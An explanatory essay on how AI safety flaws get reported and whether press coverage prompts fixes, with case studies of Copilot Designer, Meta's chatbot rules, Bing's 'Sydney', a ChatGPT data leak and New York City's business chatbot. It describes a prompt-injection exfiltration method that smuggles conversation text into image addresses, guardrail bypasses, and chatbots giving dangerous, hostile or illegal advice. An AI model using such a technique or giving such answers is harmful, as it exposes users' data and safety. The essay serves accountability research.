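# Press coverage as the way to get AI safety flaws fixed

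## How flaws are reported in software, and why AI behaviour is harder to report

Flaw reporting means telling a product's maker about a fault so that it can be fixed before it does more harm. Security researchers and software companies have been working out rules for this since the late 1980s. AI companies have adopted much of the resulting set of rules and procedures, but these fit badly when the fault is in a chatbot's answers rather than its code, as many are. Some people who found flaws and got no result from the company have gone to a journalist instead, and in some cases the company made a change only after the journalist asked about the flaw or published a story.

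Suppose a researcher with no connection to the company behind a popular chatbot asks it how to clean a bathroom floor, and it recommends mixing two household products that together give off a poisonous gas. She saves the transcript. The company's site has a feedback button, an address for security bugs and a form for offensive content, but none of them seems meant for dangerous cleaning advice. A rival company's chatbot then gives her much the same answer, so she has two companies to tell and doesn't know how to reach the right people at either.

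Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who designed a shared reporting form for AI flaws in *FLARE-AI*, recount that researchers asked them several times where to send a flaw that affected more than one developer. Often it had to go to several places, each with its own form. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, or could not tell which channel took which flaw.

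### The basic terms

A *flaw* is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm. This definition is deliberately broad. Longpre and colleagues use a very similar one, which covers accidents as well as attacks, and faults that have not yet hurt anyone. The chatbot's cleaning advice is a *behavioural flaw* because the fault lies in the model's output, while the software around it works as its engineers intended.

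A *security vulnerability* is a weakness that lets an attacker reach data, accounts or functions they should not have, such as a hole in the chatbot's website that let a stranger read the researcher's saved conversations. An *incident* is a real event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a policy breach. A clear example here would be a user who followed the advice and ended up in hospital. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. If the chatbot refuses an open request for a way to make the gas but complies when the asker disguises the request, the disguised request is a jailbreak. The researcher got the advice by asking an ordinary question, without a jailbreak.

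### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Software flaws are usually reported through *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports between finders and software makers since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* follows a vulnerability from its discovery to the day users install the fix.

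1. The finder sends a private report to the vendor, the company that makes the software. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities in other companies' products as well as Google's own, sends a detailed technical description together with the date on which it will publish.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report. Many vendors have nobody ready to do so, particularly if they are small or new to the internet, as CERT/CC, in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), warns.
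3. The vendor's analysts reproduce the fault, to make sure that the report is accurate, and rank it against the other reports in the queue.
4. Engineers write and test a fix, normally a change to the code known as a patch, and the finder confirms that it works. Project Zero has seen several first patches that were incomplete or opened a new hole.
5. The vulnerability receives an identifier, usually a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which the non-profit MITRE launched in 1999. Anyone who runs the software can then look up whether the problem concerns them.
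6. Vendor and finder publish an advisory, and the people who run the software install the patch. Until they do, they remain exposed.

Governments have since written parts of this into law. For example, American civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have one too.

### The old dispute, and what a deadline adds

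Nothing in the six steps forces a vendor to act quickly. The security writer Bruce Schneier gave an economic reason in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (January 2007). He argued that a vulnerability hurts users much more than it hurts the company that sold the software, so the company treats it as a public-relations problem and acts when the publicity becomes bad enough. Schneier recalled vendors who ignored private reports, dismissed vague public warnings as "theoretical" and sometimes threatened researchers with legal action. By his account, vendors began to fix flaws only when researchers published complete details, and private reporting worked afterwards because vendors knew the details would be published if they did nothing.

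Publishing everything at once, or *full disclosure*, was by then an old practice. *Wearing Many Hats* (Goerzen and Coleman) traces how hackers negotiated it during the 1990s as they became respectable security professionals. Vendors hated it. Culp wrote *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) as manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, after a year of destructive worms such as Code Red and Nimda, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. Each worm used a vulnerability for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and some copied the published code down to the file names. Culp wanted finders to report flaws privately and, once a patch existed, to publish which products had the problem and what damage it could do, but not how to exploit it.

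Schneier and Culp were partly arguing about different things. By Culp's account, vendors had released patches long before the worms struck, in some cases a year before. His evidence shows that published exploit code helps attackers against people who have not updated. It shows little about Schneier's point, which was whether vendors would have written those patches without the threat of exposure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides better, statistical evidence on that question. It estimates from vulnerability records that disclosure makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a missing patch at any given moment. This estimate concerns vendors' speed and leaves open how much damage attackers did in the meantime.

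Under a *disclosure deadline*, the finder names a date on which she will publish the flaw whether or not the vendor has fixed it. This gives her leverage without legal power, because the vendor can't prevent publication by ignoring her. Before adopting a 90-day deadline, Project Zero's researchers had let vendors set the timing for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. By July 2025, the team had published only 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a patch under the deadline, so 95.5% were fixed in time.

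The figure is impressive, but it has no comparison group, and few people who find flaws have Google's name behind them. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritise its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for bugs that other people reported.

Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter because AI models have made it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw while the vendor is still fixing it. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced in November that Project Zero would publish 90 days after a report in nearly all cases, and that this deadline would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days later, covers bugs the company finds in other people's software. From January 2027,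 Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest, down from 90, and will aim to call in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a response from the vendor.

### What changes when the flaw is behavioural

Suppose the researcher follows the same procedure with her transcript. An analyst at the company types in her question and gets a safe answer. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the dangerous answer comes up once in a thousand times, an analyst who asks twenty times has about a 98% chance of never seeing it. But if ten thousand people ask that question each week, about ten will get the dangerous answer.

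In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) conclude that a report about a model has to meet a statistical standard. Everybody expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use to the filter's maker, and even thousands may lead only to an update of the training data. A repeatable way to get past the filter is worth reporting. Some outputs are unacceptable to a developer even once, and somebody has to judge, case by case, whether a given answer is one of them.

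The product may also change in the meantime. Most consumer models run on the developer's servers, where users cannot easily see which version produced an answer, and nobody outside the company can restore the old behaviour after a change. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need reports to state the model, its version, the product through which the user reached it and the user's location. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name, but either leave the other details to free text or have no place for them.

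Even if the analyst does see the dangerous answer, the company may not agree that it is a flaw. The CVE catalogue counts a weakness as a vulnerability only if it damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, and bad cleaning advice damages none of them. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope, so the finder has to rely on the developer's own documents. If those documents never mention household chemicals, she has little to cite. The broader definition lets her appeal to an implied policy, but the company can deny an implied policy more easily than a written one.

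Facebook's moderation system shows how hard it is to settle such arguments from outside. Models and human reviewers apply an intricate rulebook to billions of people, and Cattell and colleagues point out that a damning example may be an ordinary mistake of a kind the company already expects. The company can also dismiss a valid report by asserting that the system is performing within its parameters, and the finder has no data to check that claim. The proposal from Cattell and colleagues includes an independent panel for these disputes. Companies' disclosure policies are little help because they treat harmful output and hallucination (the confident invention of facts) inconsistently, as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) documents.

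A developer that accepts the report still has no faulty line of code to correct. It may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or narrow what it is for. A filter that catches the researcher's exact question would be quicker, but the model could still give the same advice when the question is reworded, so the flaw may be only partly fixed. Software security has a milder version of this problem. Silvanovich notes that Project Zero often has to write to a vendor several times before the two agree on whether a bug is fixed, and the team no longer lets its publication date depend on the answer. Such disagreement will probably be normal for behavioural flaws. A deadline puts less pressure on a company if it can announce an improvement on day 89 and nobody outside can readily tell how large it is.

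Assigning an identifier to an AI flaw is hard for much the same reason. NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and software, argues that CVE numbers exist for discrete, fixable weaknesses, whereas most attacks on AI exploit either the normal working of a model or the design of the application around it. It would give numbers only to flaws in the surrounding software, with deliberate poisoning of training data as a grey area. As a vendor, NVIDIA has a stake in what counts against vendors, but the CVE Program had not settled the question either. Its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* from the run-up to a 2025 conference record a working group still trying to clarify when an AI-related vulnerability gets a number. In 2019, a security firm found a way past Cylance's malware detector, and CERT/CC published a note about it, but no CVE number followed. Without a number, two people who find the same behaviour have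 no common label for it.

A flaw found in one chatbot may also affect others, which makes it harder to know whom to tell. CERT/CC ran into an extreme version of this problem with classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Specially altered inputs can mislead any classifier that learns by gradient descent, a standard training method. The people who devised gradient descent had not put it into any product, and CERT/CC's staff found it hard to work out which products relied on it. The makers of chatbots are known, but Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to write to each company. Sharing a report more widely can also cause problems. Project Zero generally declines to share its reports beyond the vendor, because it has seen a higher risk of leaks and slower patches when others did.

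The case for publishing an unfixed flaw is also weaker for some behavioural flaws. Project Zero defends the practice partly by arguing that turning a typical bug report into a working attack still takes considerable skill and work. But many jailbreaks are plain text that anyone can paste into a chat window, so Culp's objection to recipes applies fully to them.

Finally, the person who gets hurt may not be a customer of the company. The software vendors Schneier described ignored people who had at least bought their products. If a man follows the cleaning advice and his small daughter breathes the gas, she can't put pressure on the company by cancelling an account. A group that a biased model treats unfairly may be in a similar position when somebody else chose to use the model. Some outsiders can still get attention. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging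 that ChatGPT had been trained on its articles without permission. Cattell and colleagues partly attribute the attention the suit received to the newspaper's money and media reach, which smaller injured parties often lack.

### Where a finder can turn

The researcher with the transcript has five routes open to her, and she can use more than one.

| Route | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Company | The developer's staff receive the report through a form, an e-mail address or a feedback button and decide what to do with it. |
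| Bounty | A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for valid reports within a stated scope, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. |
| Coordinator | A body independent of the developer, such as CERT/CC, passes the report to everyone affected and manages the timing. |
| Regulator | A public authority receives a complaint and decides whether to use its legal powers. |
| Press | A journalist looks into the finding, sends the company a request for comment (questions with a deadline for reply) and may publish. |

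## Did the coverage cause the fix? Cases and measurements

A company that changes its chatbot two days after a critical story may have been responding to the story, but it may also have been testing the change for weeks or have heard from a regulator the same morning. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what happened before the journalist contacted the company.

### A test for "fixed only after coverage"

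Saying that coverage caused a fix implies that the company would have left the flaw alone, or fixed it much later, if no journalist had taken an interest. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but four questions help to judge how likely that is.

1. Did anyone report the flaw privately before the press became involved? If not, the journalist may simply have been the first person to tell the company, and an ordinary report might have worked as well.
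2. What did the company do with the report? A closed ticket suggests that no fix was coming. If engineers were already working on the flaw, one probably was.
3. How soon after the press contact did the system's behaviour change? The clock starts with the request for comment, because a company can act before the story appears.
4. Was anything else pressing on the company at the time, such as a lawsuit or a letter from a regulator?

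A fix soon after a story is stronger evidence that the coverage caused it if the company had long left the flaw alone. If a company fixes reported flaws at a steady rate, with an average wait of 60 days, the probability that a fix falls within two days after a story by coincidence is 1 − e^(−2/60), or about 3%. With an average wait of three weeks, it is about 9%. This calculation assumes that the story's date is unrelated to other events that could prompt a fix. But a finder who has lost patience may write to a journalist, a regulator and a senator in the same week, and then the timing can't show which of them the company was reacting to.

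### Microsoft's Copilot Designer

Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, had no part in developing it and tested it in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). He made his first report on 1 December 2023, about a way around some of DALL-E 3's guardrails. His managers sent him to Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. Staff there closed the case the same day because it did not seem to affect Microsoft's own network or accounts, and suggested he try OpenAI's website. Jones told GeekWire that he submitted the details there on 9 December and got no reply.

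On 14 December, Jones published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. He deleted it after his manager told him Microsoft's legal department demanded it. Both companies later said they had investigated his technique and that it did not get past their safety filters. If they are right, there was little to fix in December, and any evidence that coverage caused a fix has to come from what Jones reported next.

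Jones found that Copilot Designer put violent or sexualised content into pictures for users who had not asked for it. A request for a picture of a road accident, for example, sometimes produced a woman in her underwear. On 14 February 2024 he described several such results in a post on an internal forum, and he later attached the post to *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), his letter to the company's board. He complained of alarming pictures about abortion rights and of photorealistic teenagers with assault rifles, which he said he had reported before. The post received more than 70,000 views.

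On 6 March Jones sent the letter to the board and another to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The business news channel CNBC, to which he had shown some of the pictures, first reported the letters. By Friday 8 March the generator refused several phrases from the abortion debate and a slang term for cannabis. It also refused to draw the armed teenagers, which it had still done earlier that week, as IBTimes UK noted in *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*. Microsoft thus blocked some of these prompts within two days of a news story, after they had kept working for three weeks following a widely read internal post.

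Jones's description of Microsoft's intake helps explain the three weeks. E-mail to the Office of Responsible AI went to five employees. People who wrote to it received no tracking number, and Jones knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader of the Copilot Designer team told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the team. This is one employee's account, and Microsoft described its internal channels as robust. But if Jones's account is accurate, CNBC may have been the first to show the examples to people who could block them and had a reason to hurry.

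The fourth question is harder to answer in favour of either Microsoft or the press. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, confirmed with the FTC that it received its letter on the day of CNBC's story. Jones had met Senate staff the month before. Google had just stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after an outcry over historically false pictures, and WHDH compared the two cases in its coverage. Microsoft had also already had a scandal with the same tool in January, when 404 Media traced sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift to online groups that used it. The site's *Microsoft Makes Swift Changes to AI Tool* describes the protections that Microsoft then added.

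Microsoft did not credit anyone. Its spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments and putting additional controls in place", a statement that Neowin reprinted and that is consistent with almost any cause. Public exposure most likely determined when Microsoft blocked these prompts, and the FTC letter may have been a second reason. The fix was also narrow, since CNBC could still get violent accident scenes and pictures of copyrighted Disney characters after the change. Microsoft never withdrew the product, and AIWI's *Shane Jones*, a case study by an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, found no public record of whether the board or the FTC acted on Jones's requests.

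Jones's experience applies only partly to third-party researchers. He could post on an internal forum and meet a senior leader, and reporters could describe him as a Microsoft engineer, which made the story more newsworthy. Outsiders lack these advantages, though their employers are less likely to order a post taken down. One outsider, the artist Josh McDuffie, said he spent weeks reporting a way around the same tool's safeguards without getting an answer, according to The Decoder. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that Microsoft handled incoming reports poorly, but weaker evidence that an unknown researcher could have interested CNBC.

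### Meta's rules on "sensual" chats

Meta changed a written rule, which makes the change easier to date. *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages, told staff and contractors which chatbot answers to treat as acceptable. Reuters obtained it and found that the rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

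Reuters sent Meta questions in August 2025 and published its report on 14 August. Meta confirmed that it had removed the passages after receiving the questions, according to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The removal therefore came less than two weeks after the questions arrived and before publication. Senator Edward Markey later wrote that Meta had left the rules alone until the report made them public (Markey, 2025), which contradicts Reuters' account. Meta's admission is stronger evidence than anything in the Copilot Designer case, because a company that had already planned to delete the passages would have had good reason to say so.

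People inside Meta had raised related concerns long before. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to romantic chatbots that posed as minors for adult users, according to messages in court documents from a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. In a March 2024 message, an employee wrote that safety staff had pushed hard for parental controls but managers had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (DZRH News, 2026) carries Reuters' account of the messages and Meta's reply that the state had cherry-picked them. The messages concerned the products, and none of those quoted mentions the passage that Reuters found. Outsiders could not have reported that passage because Meta had not published the document.

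Meta was under plenty of other pressure. The Wall Street Journal reported on 26 April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users who identified themselves as children. A month later the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and the offices of 27 other states asked Meta to say by 10 June whether it would stop this. Yet the passage stayed in Meta's rules for more than three months after the newspaper story and more than two months after the states' letter. Meta finally removed it because it was asked about a particular sentence in those rules. A company can answer a general complaint about role-play with a general assurance, but Meta would have had to defend that sentence in print.

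How much the chatbots' behaviour changed is much less clear. Meta's spokesman said the company had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to provide the revised document. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its existing rules inconsistently, so the deletion of a sentence does not show that the chatbots stopped doing what it had allowed. Changes to the product came later and had more causes. By 30 August Meta had announced interim training changes to keep its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers. The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) attributes these changes to criticism and growing political pressure. In January 2026, with the New Mexico trial due the following month, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had built a new version.

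### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023 Microsoft released a preview of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, published a conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney and declared its love for him. That same week, Microsoft limited users to five turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* dates the limits to 17 February. Microsoft's stated reason, in *The new Bing & Edge*, was that very long sessions could confuse the model.

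Microsoft had been testing earlier versions of Sydney in India since late 2020, and a user there, Deepa Gupta, complained on the company's support forum on 23 November 2022. That was before the press coverage, though the dates of the coverage and the fix alone suggest that the press forced a fix within days. Gupta said Sydney had answered a threat to report it with "You are irrelevant and doomed." In *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Mollman (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic but found them similar to those Roose received.

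The complaint accomplished nothing on the forum, where a customer service representative replied that she was not sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, said in February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any complaints of this kind. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that Parakhin later conceded his team's analysis seemed to have missed a few.

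So far the case resembles Jones's. But The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* reports that Microsoft had spent months tuning its Bing models to fix aggressive or disturbing responses that went back to November. This is hard to reconcile with Parakhin's first statement. Perhaps the engineers had seen the behaviour in their own tests and nobody had shown them the forum. Roose's column cannot have started this work, because it was already under way.

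The column may still have prompted the cap on conversation length. Months of tuning had not stopped the behaviour, and a cap required no change to the model. It also affected relatively few users, since by Microsoft's figures the vast majority found their answers within five turns. Roose was not the only source of pressure, because other testers were posting strange conversations on Twitter at the same time, and Elon Musk, who then ran the site, drew attention to some of them. Public attention probably hastened a stopgap for a flaw that Microsoft was already trying to fix.

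### ChatGPT's data leak

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found a security vulnerability in ChatGPT that could let an attacker steal parts of a user's conversation. ChatGPT could display images from other websites, which the user's device loaded by requesting their web addresses. If an attacker got ChatGPT to write parts of the conversation into the address of an image on the attacker's server, the request would send that text to the server. The attacker could do this through a custom chatbot built on ChatGPT or by persuading the user to paste in a prepared text.

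Rehberger first reported the problem to OpenAI in April 2023. On 13 November he sent a working demonstration, a chatbot that played tic-tac-toe while copying the player's conversation to an outside server. OpenAI closed the ticket two days later as "Not Applicable", and nobody answered his two follow-up messages. He published the flaw in December with a video. OpenAI then added a check that ChatGPT ran before displaying an image. According to Collins, in *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw*, the leak still worked some of the time, and the iPhone app had no such check.

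This is the clearest of the five cases on the first two questions. OpenAI had known about the flaw for about eight months and had rejected the latest report in writing. No regulator or plaintiff is known to have been pressing the company about it. OpenAI might have been preparing a fix since April, but then it would be odd to close the November ticket as not applicable.

But the case is evidence for publication by the finder and provides little evidence about journalism, because Collins wrote about the flaw after OpenAI had acted. Embarrassment may also not have been OpenAI's main reason for acting. Once Rehberger had shown that the attack worked, other people could try to build it, so the danger to users rose along with the bad publicity. A news story that describes a flaw only in general terms adds publicity but little danger, so it might have done less to make OpenAI act.

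### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It used Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 city web pages. On 29 March 2024, The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, reported that the chatbot advised people to break the law. For example, it told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, and landlords they could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

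Mayor Eric Adams said on 2 April that he had given the whole story to the chatbot's team and told them to fix the problems. So a news story reached the responsible staff within four days, which neither Jones's mailbox nor Gupta's forum post had done. The city also rewrote the warnings on the chatbot's page to tell users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. But the chatbot was still giving wrong answers that day. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* reports that when reporters asked whether they could use it for professional business advice, it replied that they could.

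The reporters saw one possible sign of a repair. They twice asked a question that a reader had posted and got answers very different from the one he got, including a new statement that the chatbot was not a lawyer. The city may have been adjusting the system, though random variation would explain some of the difference.

Adams kept the chatbot running until he left office. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut it down, calling it unusable and citing its cost while the city faced a budget gap. The 2024 story had surely damaged the chatbot's reputation, but the decision to end it came almost two years later and took a new mayor and a shortage of money.

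No private report is known to have preceded the story, so we can't tell from this case whether one would have worked. The case does suggest that publicity can make an organisation want to fix a flaw without giving it the means to do so. The Markup found errors on housing, labour and consumer law, which the city couldn't fix by blocking a short list of phrases.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Earlier warning | What changed, and when | Other pressure | Likely effect of coverage |
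|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Designer | Jones's reports from December 2023 and internal post of 14 February 2024 | Microsoft blocked some prompts by 8 March 2024, two days after CNBC's story | FTC letter on the day of the story; earlier deepfake scandal | Probably decided the date of a partial fix |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Safety staff objected to romantic chatbots in early 2024; no known report of the passage itself | Meta deleted the passages in August 2025, after Reuters' questions and before its story | Letter from 28 states in May 2025 | Caused the deletion; contributed to later changes |
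| Bing's "Sydney" | Forum complaint of 23 November 2022 | Microsoft capped conversations on 17 February 2023, in the week of Roose's column | Testers' posts on Twitter | Probably hastened a stopgap; tuning had begun earlier |
| ChatGPT data leak | Rehberger's reports of April and November 2023 | OpenAI added a partial check after he published in December 2023 | None known | His own publication probably caused the fix |
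| New York City's chatbot | None known | The city rewrote its warnings within four days; wrong advice continued | Readers' own bad answers | Changed the warnings |

The quick changes in the table were all fairly easy to make. Microsoft filtered some phrases and limited the length of conversations, Meta deleted text, OpenAI added a check, and New York reworded a web page. None of these changes required retraining a model. Coverage seems to work best when an easy fix is available, but an easy fix may leave much of the flaw in place.

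### What happened to companies that auditors named

Five well-known cases can't show how often coverage works. That requires comparing companies that faced publicity with companies that did not, and the best-known attempt concerns face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying a face in a photograph as a man's or a woman's, and named the companies. They used portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women.

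Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not tested or named. The table shows how often each product misclassified darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Error rate in the first audit | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
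| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

In August 2018, the named companies' error rates across all faces ranged from 0.5% to 4.4%, compared with 6.6% for Kairos and 8.7% for Amazon. Amazon had plenty of money and engineers, so company size alone can't explain the gap.

Two features of the study's design limit what we can conclude from it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so their products may have improved as well, from a worse starting point. The auditors had also sent the three named companies their results before publication, so the comparison is between companies that received both a private report and public criticism and companies that received neither. It suggests that the audit as a whole had an effect, but the private report might have produced part of it. No company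 received only the private report, which would have been the most useful comparison for a finder deciding whether to call a journalist.

*Saving Face* (2020), a later study by Raji, Gebru and colleagues, found that companies had improved mainly on the tasks auditors had tested, and that gaps between groups of people remained on other face-analysis tasks. Microsoft's response to CNBC was similar on a smaller scale. It added a filter for some of the published examples but changed little about pictures of accidents. Repeating only the published test therefore tends to overestimate the fix. The face-analysis products have since largely disappeared. IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classifier.

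*Gender Shades* is also an unusually successful audit. In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues reviewed audits by academics, journalists, civil society groups, regulators and others. They concluded that only some had led to the accountability their makers wanted, and that the outcome depended on the audit's finding, its design and the institutions around it. Microsoft's fall from 20.8% to 1.5% is one of the best outcomes on record, so it is a poor guide to what a researcher can expect from a typical audit.

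### Disclosure and the speed of patches

Research on ordinary software has larger samples. Arora and colleagues estimated a speed-up of nearly two and a half times, which would cut an average wait of 100 days to about 40 if the rate were constant. They also found that vendors patched severe vulnerabilities faster, and responded more slowly when somebody other than CERT/CC had disclosed the vulnerability. The slower response suggests that it matters who publishes. CERT/CC had a reputation with vendors and their customers that a lone researcher with a blog lacks.

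The estimate applies only partly to AI. It concerns entries in vulnerability records, which security staff read, while newspaper stories reach a different audience. It also measures the release of a patch, which happens on a specific date. OpenAI's check for image addresses resembles a patch, so the Rehberger case fits this research fairly well. New York's chatbot had no comparable fix, because its answers could improve somewhat on questions about tips and still be wrong about housing vouchers.

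A recent contrast between public and private reports looks at first like further support. Alt Security, a cybersecurity firm, searched for vulnerabilities in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI assistants to other programs. The firm reported that developers had fixed all five vulnerabilities it had made public. Many of the dozens it had disclosed only privately were still not fixed, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 25 November 2026).

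Fixes may well lead to publicity, rather than the other way round. Under coordinated disclosure, finders normally wait for a fix before they publish, so fixed flaws accumulate in the public group whether or not publicity has any effect. Suppose a firm reports 50 flaws, developers fix five of them as part of their ordinary work, and the firm then publishes those five. The fix rate is 100% among the public flaws and zero among the private ones, although publicity caused none of the fixes. One of Alt Security's examples fits this pattern. On 27 October, about a month before the news story, Amazon Web Services published a bulletin confirming a flaw in its software, advising customers to upgrade and thanking the researcher who had reported it.

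The private reports may also be newer. Alt Security used an AI tool to speed up its search, and one of its researchers told Matthews that this stage took three days. Developers who receive that many reports at once will have a backlog even if they take every one seriously. To test whether publicity helped, one would need to know when each flaw was reported, fixed and published, and then look only at flaws that were still open when the firm published them.

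### The cases that left no story

Any collection of press cases has a selection problem. If a company fixes a flaw within a week of a private report, the finder has little to complain about and a journalist has little to write about. These quiet fixes are missing from the record, which makes coverage look more necessary than it is. But many reports that companies ignored are missing too, because no journalist covered them. Including them might make coverage look more useful.

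Suppose companies receive 100 private reports of flaws, journalists cover ten of them, and companies fix seven of those ten. If companies also fix 80 of the 90 flaws that got no coverage, the fix rate is 89% without coverage and 70% with it. If they fix only 20 of the 90, the rate without coverage is 22%. In both cases, a newspaper reader sees the same seven flaws fixed after a story. Even knowing both rates wouldn't show whether coverage helps, because finders often turn to the press with flaws that a company has already declined to fix. Coverage could raise the chance of a fix for every one of these flaws and still have the lower fix rate.

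Gupta's complaint shows how easily an ignored report can vanish. It became news only in February 2023, after Roose's column had made Sydney famous and people looked for earlier signs. According to a later update to *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023), Microsoft's forum has since gone offline, but an archived copy of the thread survives. If the finished product had behaved well, probably nobody outside the forum would have read the post. The cases that come to mind most easily, such as Google's health answers in AI Overviews or the sexualised images that people made with xAI's chatbot Grok, are likewise the ones that received heavy coverage.

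Journalists' follow-up is also uneven. The Markup went back to New York's chatbot four days after its story and found it was still giving bad advice. If an outlet moves on once a company announces a change, its coverage looks successful whether or not the change worked.

Companies could supply the missing numbers from their intake records, with the date of each report, the date of any fix and whether a journalist had contacted the company. Project Zero can state how often vendors meet its deadline because it keeps such a record for its own reports. Microsoft may not have been able to do the same for its responsible AI reports in early 2024, because reports sent to the mailbox Jones described got no tracking numbers.

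## Documenting a flaw and testing a claimed fix

Someone who finds a flaw can keep their own dated record of it, whatever the company does with its copy. The record needs more detail than a screenshot of one bad answer, so that an analyst who has never met the finder can reproduce the behaviour. The finder will also need that detail to repeat the original test when the company announces a fix and see whether the behaviour has stopped.

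### What goes into the report

The researcher whose chatbot recommended mixing two household products should write down the following.

| Item | What she records |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The names the product displays, or "not shown" |
| Product and access route | The company's app or website, another firm's product built on the model, or the API (the interface through which other programs use the model) |
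| Settings | Modes such as web search, memory of earlier chats, custom instructions, and the type and stated age of the account |
| Date | The day and time of every trial, with the time zone |
| Location | The country, and the region if answers vary within it |
| Transcript | The whole conversation as text, from the first message, with a screenshot |
| Trials | How often she asked, how often the answer was harmful, and how she decided |
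| Policy breached | The sentence in the developer's published rules, or the implied rule and why it applies |
| Who is harmed | The people likely to ask, and anyone else the answer puts at risk |
| How badly | The injury, how likely it is, and whether people recover from it |
| Publication | Whom else she has told, and when she plans to publish |

Some of these entries are needed to repeat the test. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, with or without an extended thinking mode, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, the API or other companies' products, such as the programming tool Cursor. Recipients of reports also told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a flaw is already public, because this affects its urgency. Of the 12 reporting systems the researchers surveyed, only those of CERT/CC and Google's bug programme included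 this question.

Common Sense Media's *Google Search* is a good model for the rest. The American non-profit assessed two AI features in Google's search engine, AI Overviews (summaries that appear above the search results) and AI Mode (a chatbot within the same site). The testers gave their dates (19 May to 1 July 2026), the ages on their test accounts (11 and 15), the state of the content filter and the number of interactions (2,624). They also gave their location, the San Francisco Bay Area, which mattered because Google's answers named nearby hospitals and treatment programmes. AI Mode used earlier messages in a session to interpret later ones, so a transcript that starts at the harmful answer may leave out what led to it.

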